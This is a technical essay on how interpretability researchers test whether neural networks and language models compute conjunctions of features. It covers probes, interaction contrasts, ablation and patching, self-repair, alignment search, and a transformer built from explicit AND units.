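Adler and colleagues could recover a formula from the weights of a 16-unit network, but a language model has far too many weights for that. Researchers usually start by training a probe, either a classifier or a regression, on a layer's activations. A probe that detects "a king and France" is weak evidence that the network has combined the two features, because the probe may have combined them itself, and even an untrained layer can contain the combination.

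### A sum can pass for an AND

Suppose one unit copies *a* (king), another copies *b* (France), and nothing in the network has combined them. Their sum is 0, 1 or 2, so a probe that adds the two units and applies a cut-off of 1.5 classifies *a* AND *b* perfectly, with the probe's cut-off as the only nonlinear step.

A regression is a stricter test because it has to output the value of the AND. If all four cases are equally common, the best weighted sum is (*a* + *b*)/2 − 1/4. It gives −1/4 when neither feature is present, 1/4 when one is and 3/4 when both are, so it is always off by 1/4. It still explains two thirds of the variance, so a probe provides evidence of a conjunction only if it explains more than that.

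The best sum explains less of the variance when the features are rare. If *a* and *b* are independent and each is present with probability *p*, it explains 2*p*/(1 + *p*) of the variance, or about 2 per cent for *p* = 0.01. The classifier with a cut-off of 1.5 remains perfect at any *p*.

When features are graded, a linear classifier can fail to separate their conjunction exactly. A reader of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) gave the example of two numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, where each feature counts as present if its number exceeds 0.5. No straight line separates the cases where both are present from the rest. But predicting that both are present whenever the sum exceeds 4/3 is right 11 times in 12, which many studies would report as a successful probe.

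### The interaction contrast

A simple calculation separates an AND from a sum. Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be any measured quantity, such as a unit's activation or a probe's score before its cut-off. The interaction contrast is

*f*(1, 1) − *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 1) + *f*(0, 0).

The contrast is 1 for AND and 0 for any weighted sum of the two features plus a constant, because the weights and the constant cancel. It is −1 for OR and −2 for XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of the features is present. A nonzero contrast shows that the features interact, and the four values show how they interact. In a language model, other features vary too, so each of the four terms must be averaged over many texts.

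The contrast of a weighted sum of units is the same weighted sum of the units' contrasts, so if every unit has a contrast of 0, no linear readout of the layer can output the AND. In the distributed layer from the opening example, units 1 and 2 have contrasts of 0 and units 3 and 4 have contrasts of −1. The readout gives units 3 and 4 a weight of −0.5 each, so its contrast of 1 comes entirely from them.

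In the dense circuit in *Compressed Computation*, only class A units respond when both features are active and all other inputs are off. But their contrast is 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0, so they only add the effects of the two features. The contrast is −0.1 for each B class and 0.05 for class C, so the interaction comes from units that are inactive when the conjunction is true.

The contrast depends on the scale used. A sum with a cut-off has a contrast of 1, so one has to calculate the contrast before applying any cut-off. Converting a score to a probability can also create an interaction. Log-odds of −4, −2, −2 and 0 are a pure sum, but they convert to probabilities of about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.5, which have a contrast of 0.28.

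### Interactions among many inputs

The contrast extends to any set of inputs *S*. For each subset *T*, one measures the output *f*(*T*) with only the members of *T* present, then adds these outputs with alternating signs:

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *f*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*.

For three inputs, the Harsanyi interaction (named after the game theorist John Harsanyi) is the output with all three present, minus the three outputs with two present, plus the three with one present, minus the output with none. An AND of *k* inputs has an interaction of 1 for the full set of *k* and 0 for every other set.

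Researchers usually apply this to the words of a sentence or the regions of an image, masking the ones that should be absent. With *n* inputs there are 2^*n* possible interactions, which add up to the network's output on the complete input. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports that only a few interactions were large in the trained networks it examined, and most were close to zero.

The OR of ten inputs has 1,023 nonzero AND interactions, one for every non-empty subset. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) therefore adds a separate type of interaction for OR, which makes the description much shorter. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) compares the interactions found in different networks. Its method produced a sparser set than the original Harsanyi calculation, and that set generalized better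 across networks.

Interactions among many inputs are hard to measure. An interaction among ten inputs combines 1,024 outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors of the same size, the total error is typically 32 times that size. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) acknowledges this sensitivity and removes noise from the outputs before showing that such interactions are near zero. The sparsity it reports therefore depends partly on the noise removal.

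These studies describe what function a network computes, but not where the network computes it. In the opening example, the interaction between king and France is 1 whether the next layer reads the conjunction from the localised, replicated or distributed layer. To locate the conjunction, one would have to calculate the interaction for each unit's activation.

### Random layers contain every AND

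A nonzero contrast shows that a nonlinear step has combined the features, but the network need not have learned that step. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable at once, provided that few features are active. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the units have no bias terms. As in the random-subset construction, halving the allowed error quadruples the required width, ignoring logarithmic factors.

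The readout compares same-sign units with opposite-sign units, as in the dense circuit. The table gives the average activation of each group when the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is active.

| Features present | Same-sign units | Opposite-sign units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Units with opposite weights on the two features respond less when both are present, because the weights partly cancel. Dividing the difference in response by 0.47 gives an estimate of the AND. In a layer of 1,000 such units, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1 when both features are present and 0.08 when one is. Its average contrast is 1, as it would be in a network that had learned the conjunction.

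Each readout in the proof is constructed from the network's weights, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find that readout. But training did find similar readouts in Newgas's test with a frozen random layer. Results from a probe for a conjunction therefore need to be compared with results from an untrained copy of the network.

### Probing for XOR

Subtracting the best sum from AND leaves 1/4 when *a* and *b* are equal and −1/4 when they differ. This remainder is XOR with its sign reversed and its scale changed. XOR is therefore the part of AND that a sum cannot reproduce, so it is a better target for a probe than AND. If all four cases are equally common and the layer holds only *a* and *b*, a linear probe for XOR can be right at most 75% of the time, which it can achieve by computing OR.

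Marks tested this on the language model Llama 2 13B. The inputs were statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop recovered the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains *not*" almost perfectly, though this XOR had no obvious use in the model. The same was true of every other pair of features that Marks tried, including a pair from texts that ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

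Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem on random layers could explain this. Marks had tested a similar idea by shuffling the model's weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled model, but their accuracy on XOR was no higher than the 75 per cent available from OR. However, the test used only 2,400 training statements for activations with 5,120 dimensions, so the probes could have overfit and missed a faint signal. In a reader's simulation of ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, XOR was readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. These tests are evidence against random mixing being the whole explanation.

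Another reply proposed that XOR is a by-product of interference. If the model represents "Alice" along a slightly different direction when "not" is present, the difference between the two directions is active only when both words are present. A probe along that difference reads their AND, which also makes XOR available because XOR equals *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*). Some combinations may also be useful to the model. For example, it has to reverse a statement's truth value to judge whether the negated statement is true.

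It is unclear how general the result is. One reader tried to reproduce it in a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews as the two features. Probes were over 90 per cent accurate on each feature but only 75 per cent accurate on their XOR, exactly what OR would achieve. Another reader proved that a layer needs about 2^(*n*/2) dimensions to make every XOR of *n* features readable, so 5,120 dimensions are too few for 25 features.

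Readable XORs could also make ordinary probes fail on new texts. If *b* is absent from all the training texts, *a* and *a* XOR *b* have the same value on each of them, but they have opposite values once *b* is present. Marks calculates that if both were equally prominent in the activations, the accuracy of a probe for *a* would fall to chance on texts with *b*. In practice, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, though probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

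Newgas offers a reason why probes mostly still work. In the dense circuit, reading a single feature takes weights of at most 4 on the four class outputs, while reading XOR takes weights of up to 13.3. The squared weights sum to about 46 for the feature and 267 for XOR. Most probe training penalises large weights, so it favours the plain feature when both fit the data.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

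Neuroscientists faced the same problem in the prefrontal cortex, where many neurons respond to combinations of task variables. Rigotti and colleagues called this mixed selectivity in a 2013 study of monkeys performing a memory task. Mixing is linear if the interaction contrast is zero and nonlinear otherwise. They found that nonlinear mixing gives the population's activity more dimensions. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of possible linear classifications grows exponentially with dimension.

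If one neuron encodes colour and another encodes shape, the four combinations of two colours and two shapes lie at the corners of a square. A straight line can divide the corners into two groups in 14 of the 16 possible ways, all except XOR and its opposite. A third neuron that adds colour and shape keeps the points in one plane. If it combines them nonlinearly instead, the points no longer share a plane, and a flat boundary can produce all 16 divisions.

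This kind of mixing doesn't require learning. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a network with random, fixed internal connections. In a statistical test, 99.9 per cent of its 1,000 units showed an interaction between two task variables.

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) followed such a code while two monkeys learned an XOR rule. A blue square or a green diamond predicted a reward, and the other two combinations did not. The researchers recorded 376 neurons, starting with the first training session. At first, the neurons' preferences looked like random mixtures, and colour, shape and XOR were all decodable. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to decode, and the neurons' preferences had shifted towards XOR.

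The accuracy of the XOR decoder barely changed, because random mixing had made the rule readable from the start. That result alone would have suggested that the monkeys' neurons had learned nothing. Wójcik and colleagues describe a stricter test, which trains an XOR decoder on the blue stimuli and tests it on the green ones. In simulations, accuracy on this test was at chance for random mixing and at its maximum for neurons devoted to XOR. The same test would suit a language model, with a probe trained on some kinds of text and tested on others.

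### Limiting the probe to a few units

An ordinary probe can use every unit in a layer, so its success doesn't show whether a feature is localised. Sparse probing limits the probe to *k* units and measures how accuracy changes as *k* falls. In the opening example, the probe needs only one unit in either the localised or the replicated layer, but two in the distributed layer.

A probe limited to *k* units can still classify a conjunction correctly from a sum of the inputs. In the distributed layer, a two-unit probe could use unit 1 minus unit 3, which equals the conjunction, or unit 1 plus unit 2 with a cut-off of 1.5, which classifies equally well without using any interaction. With *k* = 1, a single unit that only adds *a* and *b* would also be enough. A sparse probe therefore needs the interaction contrast as well to show that the units represent a conjunction.

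Gurnee and colleagues applied the method in 2023 to more than a hundred features in the Pythia family of language models. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the findings, single neurons in middle layers detected contexts such as French text. In early layers, single neurons could distinguish a compound word from other two-word sequences that shared one of its words, but they also responded to unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other combinations observed.

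A compound such as "social security" is a conjunction of one word and the word before it, so this result suggested a distributed code. Gurnee and colleagues took it as evidence of superposition, though they did not try to show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues add that each neuron might detect a finer property, and that the compound might be the conjunction of those properties.

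*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested newer models on the same word-pair tasks. A transcoder is a wide layer of rarely active units trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layer. Its units consistently did better than the model's own neurons on word pairs, which no neuron represented cleanly. Gemma 4 26B A4B, however, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward units for each word, and its neurons matched word pairs in 20.1 per cent of cases. That is far more than the researchers expect of any model that uses all its units on every word, and it fits a prediction by Elhage and colleagues that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. But according to the paper, a sparse probe can score well on a unit that doesn't represent the concept.

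Even a reliable score may not identify a particular set of units. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined neurons that a sparse probe had selected as signs of hallucination. The neurons detected hallucinations in new models and data sets. But across three experiments with Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with other candidates (above 0.7 or below −0.7), and resampling the data changed the selection. If a conjunction has 100 copies, a sparse probe's selection among them is likewise arbitrary.

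### Choosing examples and probes

The choice of negative examples matters more for a conjunction than for a single feature. If every negative text mentions neither a king nor France, a probe that detects only "king" will score perfectly, as will one that detects "king or France". Both the training and test sets therefore need to include texts with only one of the two features, such as texts about Danish kings or French farmers. Accuracy is also misleading for rare conjunctions, such as those in the Universal-AND task, because a probe that always answers "absent" is nearly always right.

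Correlated features can produce the same confusion. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be recognising individual words. A probe for French kings could similarly learn the name "Louis", which a network can store without combining "French" and "king". Testing the probe on kings whose names were left out of its training would reveal this.

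A search over units needs separate test data too. With 100 balanced examples and 10,000 units unrelated to the conjunction, the best unit would still correctly classify roughly 70 of the examples used to select it.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the case for linear probes, which are less able than nonlinear ones to construct a feature the model hasn't made explicit. The case is especially strong for conjunctions, because a small nonlinear probe can compute the AND or XOR of any two features it can read.

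A linear probe can, however, miss information that the network uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The output layer was about 95 per cent accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. In runs where the model arranged numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded as well. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't rule out a conjunction, particularly if the activations feed into another nonlinear layer.

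### From readable to used

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that people make about features. The table applies them to "a king and France".

| Claim | What it means for the conjunction |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts it better than one that ignores the activations |
| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder reads it to a stated accuracy |
| Identification | The analysis has found the direction that the network itself uses for it |
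| Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour |
| Causal use | Changing the conjunction changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Explanation | An account of the computation predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

A probe can support only the first two claims. The others need different evidence, and one doesn't follow from another. For example, a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour while computing it differently.

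Studies of other features show that what a probe can read may differ greatly from what the model uses to produce its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a true/false probe for Gemma 2 9B into dictionary features and found that only about 12 per cent of the features most important to the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing the shared features changed up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features important only to the probe. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a toxicity probe in a smaller Gemma model. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its score from 103 to 41 without changing the model's next word in any test. Removing those that mattered only to the output changed the next word in every test but barely changed the probe's score.

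Erasing a probe's direction can test for a conjunction only if it leaves the parts intact. In a layer that holds only *a* and *b*, a probe for their AND points along *a* + *b*. Erasing that direction leaves only the difference between *a* and *b*, so the model can no longer distinguish a text with both features from a text with neither. Its output may change a lot even though the layer never contained a conjunction.

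## Ablation and patching when units are redundant

Researchers use ablation or patching to test whether a network relies on a conjunction. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input. Patching replaces the activation with one from a run on a chosen input. Both methods can miss components that the network uses, and which ones they miss depends on whether those components feed an AND, an OR or a sum.

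### Corrupting and restoring

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two runs of a small circuit to explain the problem. Inputs *a* and *b* are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. Corrupting an input (noising) copies its value from the corrupted run into the clean run, and restoring it (denoising) does the reverse.

Suppose a later unit computes *a* AND *b*, *a* OR *b*, or simply *a* + *b*. The first table starts from the clean run.

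| Clean run | *a* | *b* | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *a* corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* corrupted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting either input of an AND switches it off, so corrupting the inputs one at a time reveals both. An OR stays on because its other input is enough, so the same method reveals neither. Starting from the corrupted run and restoring one input at a time reverses these results.

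| Corrupted run | *a* | *b* | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* restored | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting *a* puts the circuit in the same state as restoring *b*, with only *b* on. The two experiments differ only in the run they compare that state with. Subtracting the effect of restoring an input from the effect of corrupting it gives the interaction contrast from the previous section, which neither experiment can measure alone.

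Whether a unit looks like an AND or an OR in these tests also depends on which run counts as clean. A text has no French king if either part is missing. If the clean run has neither part, switching on only one therefore changes nothing, and an AND unit behaves like an OR.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron detects the combination. With random words as the corrupted input, corrupting activations identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Restoring activations identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effects of everything before it. If the corrupted input keeps "Nobel" and changes only "Peace", neither experiment can detect the part that handles "Nobel", because its activation is the same in both runs.

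### Copies that substitute and copies that add

In the replicated layer from the opening example, four units all output 1 for a French king. The effect of removing one depends on the next step, which may average their outputs or may need only one of them, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − sum).

| Copies removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step averages the copies | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
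| Next step needs any one copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the copies' effects add up, removing each one has a small effect that a sensitive measurement can detect. When the copies can substitute for one another, they behave like the inputs of an OR, and removing them one at a time doesn't change the output. Testing every group of units isn't practical, since a layer of 1,000 units has about 41 billion groups of four. Restoring units works much better for substitutable copies, because any one copy switches the output back on.

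An automated search can hide the redundancy. ACDC, the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards from the output and permanently removes each connection that has little effect. Given four interchangeable copies, it discards the first three it tests and keeps the fourth, so the search order determines which copy appears to hold the conjunction.

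Ablation can also miss the units that compute the conjunction in the distributed layer if the study uses only examples of the conjunction. Units 3 and 4, which each have a readout weight of −0.5, supply the whole interaction. Both are already off on a text about a French king, so setting them to zero has no effect. Zeroing unit 3 on a text about a Danish king raises the readout from 0 to 0.5, and patching unit 3's activation from that text into the French-king run lowers the readout from 1 to 0.5.

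### Self-repair

When a component of a language model is removed, later components often change their output in ways that partly compensate. In the best-known case, GPT-2 Small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found three attention heads that write the correct name and eight backup heads that take over when those three are removed.

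In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backup heads compensate for the loss of the main heads. Removing all three main heads lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 (in logits, the model's raw scores for possible next words), while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When they removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups caused part of the repair.

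Self-repair also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the predicted word's lost score. Some later attention layers contributed more to the score, and some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering it lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so although dropout favours copies, it can't be the only cause of self-repair.

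Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. Repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete. It varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

A model can partly make up for a removed head without any backup components. Before producing its output, the model divides its running list of numbers by a measure of their overall magnitude. Removing a head often reduces that magnitude, so the division makes the other components' contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Neurons that oppose earlier components also contribute to the repair. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

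*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argued that opposition of this kind, already active before any ablation, explains most apparent repair. The paper studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

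Of the 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change in signal. A backup that activates only after a failure would instead have stayed flat and then switched on. Fifty-two of the 68 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal levels predicted the responses at levels in between fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same pattern, and all seven were of the opposing kind.

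Deleting a component can't separate these accounts, because it tests only one level of the main signal. Suppose a later head contributes 1 − *s*, where *s* is the strength of that signal. The head contributes nothing in normal operation and 1 after a full deletion, as a dormant backup would, even though its response to *s* is linear. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied were not fully dormant, and their contribution grew gradually as more of the main heads were removed. A gradual response fits both sets of results better than an OR gate does. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only two tasks, and the linear responses they found hold only within the normal range of activations.

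A small ablation effect can therefore mean that another component can do the same job, that a component opposing the ablated one has weakened in response, or that the ablated component hardly matters. Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate with and without the main heads present, then ranking candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are missing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

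### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 Small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both corrupting and restoring to classify connections in GPT-2 Small by type of logic gate. The connections run between attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the gates describe how these large components combine. They don't show which individual units, if any, represent a conjunction.

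Chen and colleagues searched for important connections twice, once by corrupting connections and once by restoring them. They labeled a connection AND if they found it only by corrupting, OR if they found it only by restoring, and ADDER if they found it both ways. They added this double search to three existing methods: ACDC, one that estimates effects from gradients, and one that trains an on-off mask for every connection. They applied it to the name task, to choosing a later year ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), and to choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject.

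To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component on the name task. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections did considerably more damage than removing one. AND connections usually came from components with different functions, such as a head that detects a repeated word and a head that tracks the preceding word. OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected of interchangeable copies.

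The proportions depended on the search method:

| Search method | AND, OR and ADDER connections found |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Nearly equal numbers |
| Gradient estimates | Far fewer OR connections |
| Trained mask | Mostly ADDER, with few AND or OR |

These figures are therefore not a complete count of the gates in GPT-2 Small. Chen and colleagues also matched the sizes of the corrupting and restoring circuits, and two sets of equal size have equal numbers of unshared members. Under the gate definitions, the AND and OR counts would then be equal whatever the model does. ADDER gates contributed most to the output under every method.

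Combining the two searches made the circuits more complete, meaning that removing them from the model hurt its performance more. This held for circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. The gain was largest for the gradient method, which misses every OR connection when it uses corrupting alone.

Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, the average difference between two runs fell by about 22 connections with ACDC, 5 with the gradient method and 90 with the trained mask. However, the ACDC and mask circuits were hardly better at reproducing the model's output on their own, because that takes only one input per OR gate and both methods usually find one.

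### Patching along directions

Patching single units or whole heads can fail when a variable lies along a direction that mixes many units. An interchange intervention tests the more general hypothesis that the network follows a particular algorithm with named variables. The researcher replaces part of the network's activations on one input with their values on another, then checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

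Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes *a* AND *b*. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

*h*₁ = 0.94*a* − 0.34*b*

*h*₂ = 0.34*a* + 0.94*b*

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

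Suppose we think *h*₁ represents *a*. We run the network with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, then replace *h*₁ with its value when both inputs are 1. If *h*₁ did represent *a*, the answer would become "true". But *h*₁ rises only from −0.34 to 0.60, the total is 1.54, and the answer stays "false". If we instead rotate the layer back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and then undo the rotation, the total becomes 1.88 and the answer is "true". This identifies the direction of *a*, but not *a* AND *b*, which the network computes only when it applies the final cut-off.

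Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some dimensions reserved for activity that is not part of the algorithm. The researcher has to choose how many dimensions each variable gets, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

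Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches. In the first layer of a small ReLU network, DAS aligned these two intermediate variables with an accuracy of 1.00. A search over groups of units reached only 0.60, and the unit-based alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. Restricting the search to units would have suggested that the network didn't use this algorithm.

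A perfect score can be misleading, because the directions may encode the inputs used to compute a variable instead of the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by looking for such inputs within the directions they had found. In the matching task, the directions for "the first pair matches" did not contain the identity of the first object, so the layer seemed to represent the relation itself.

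The result was different for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. DAS found a perfect alignment for whether one word implied another, as "taxi" implies "vehicle". But those directions could be split into separate directions for the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. A search for "a king and France" could go wrong in the same way. It could find directions that hold *a* and *b* separately, because swapping those also changes any AND that a later layer computes from them.

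### When several explanations fit

A nonlinear map can compute an AND, which a rotation cannot. If a layer holds only *a* and *b*, its four states are the corners of a square, and an invertible nonlinear map can move those corners so that one coordinate equals *a* AND *b*. The researcher would then be attributing to the network an AND that the map computed, an error that can also occur with a nonlinear probe.

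*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. If the alignment can be any invertible map, any network can be aligned with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, for example that different inputs produce different hidden activations. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear alignments reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on the name task in language models with random, untrained weights.

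Sutter and colleagues accept that allowing only linear maps, as DAS normally does, avoids the trivial result. They point out, however, that this assumes networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Linear maps also need a control, because when Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, accuracy stayed at chance in small ones but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Comparing trained and untrained networks is still informative, because Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed.

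Several explanations can fit even a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then checked the possible explanations exhaustively. Several parts of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had several consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and tested whether the network implemented them. Both algorithms passed every interchange test in more than one place.

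This matters for conjunctions because XOR can be written as (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*), or as (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*). Only the first formula computes *a* AND *b* as an intermediate step. If two such algorithms fit a network equally well, these tests cannot establish whether the network computes *a* AND *b*.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Several working explanations are acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control a network, but finding out what the network is really doing requires stricter criteria or agreement between several kinds of test. Finding the same computation in several locations is a less serious problem than finding two algorithms that disagree about the intermediate steps. A network with four interchangeable copies has four sufficient circuits, and a full description would list them all, but it could not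 combine two conflicting algorithms in this way.

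## A language model built from explicit AND units

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows beforehand which units compute an AND, so a researcher has to use probes or ablations to establish both that a conjunction exists and where it is. Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, reduced some of this uncertainty by building language models whose feed-forward units compute an AND by multiplying two values between 0 and 1. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (July 2026), Oskin asked whether single units represent the conjunctions such a model depends on. He concluded that the first layer computes a few conjunctions in many copies, while later layers spread each conjunction over many units. The evidence for copies in the first layer is fairly good, but the evidence for spreading is weaker because the main test could give much the same result if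 every conjunction had its own unit.

### Two operands and two writes

The model is about the size of GPT-2 Small, with 125 million parameters and 12 layers. Each feed-forward layer computes 1,536 pairs of operands, *A* and *B*. Each operand is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each pair feeds one AND unit and one AND-NOT unit. The AND unit computes *A* × *B*, which is near 1 only when both operands are, as in "a king and France". The AND-NOT unit computes *A* × (1 − *B*), which is near 1 when *A* is high and *B* is low, as in "a king but not France". The layer has about as many weights as the ordinary layer it replaces.

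Each product has its own write, which training can choose freely. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) adopted this rule after an experiment with attention heads failed. The experiment tied each head's write to the vocabulary so that anyone could look up the words it promoted. The heads ended up writing the same thing regardless of the text, because a constant is enough to reproduce how common each word is overall.

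A pair with two writes can also fail to compute a conjunction. It writes nothing when *A* is 0. When *A* is 1, it writes **w**₁ if *B* is 1 and **w**₂ if *B* is 0, so its interaction contrast is **w**₁ − **w**₂. If the two writes were equal, the pair's output would depend only on *A*. In a September follow-up, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) describes *A* as a gate and *B* as a selector between two vectors.

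Each unit in the July experiment uses a trained mixing weight to blend the product with an ordinary GELU unit (a smooth relative of ReLU) that receives *A*'s weighted sum. The units are blended because layers made only of products had proved hard to train. The first paper in the series, Oskin's *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), reports that models with up to half of their feed-forward capacity in products finished training. Those with three quarters or more broke down, and the version with only products failed after about 16,000 of 273,000 steps. In the July model, the mixing weights averaged 0.81, and about a fifth were above 0.9.

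Suppose the blend is a plain weighted average with a mixing weight of 0.81, and *A*'s weighted sum is 3. If *B* is 1, an AND unit outputs about 0.81 × 0.95 + 0.19 × 3 = 1.34. If *B* is 0, the product is 0, but the unit still outputs 0.19 × 3 = 0.57. A unit for "king AND France" could then respond to a Danish king with more than 40 per cent of its full output.

### Making operands decisive without killing them

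An operand value of 0.5 says little about whether a feature is present. Oskin therefore penalises each operand value *v* by *v*(1 − *v*), which is largest when *v* is 0.5 and zero when *v* is 0 or 1. Used alone, this penalty ruined the model. Only 2 per cent of feed-forward operands ended up both decisive and responsive to the text, while most settled at 0 or 1 regardless of the input.

The average penalty equals μ(1 − μ) minus the operand's variance, where μ is the operand's mean. An operand that is 1 on a tenth of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its penalty is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. But an operand stuck at 0 also has no penalty, and training reaches that state more easily. The operand hardly changes after that, because a sigmoid is almost flat at its extremes.

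Oskin's fix adds a second penalty on any operand whose variance falls below 0.003. This raised the share of decisive, responsive operands to 25 per cent, and the trained mixing weights raised it to 78 per cent. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the second penalty cut the model's perplexity from 240 to 144 (lower is better).

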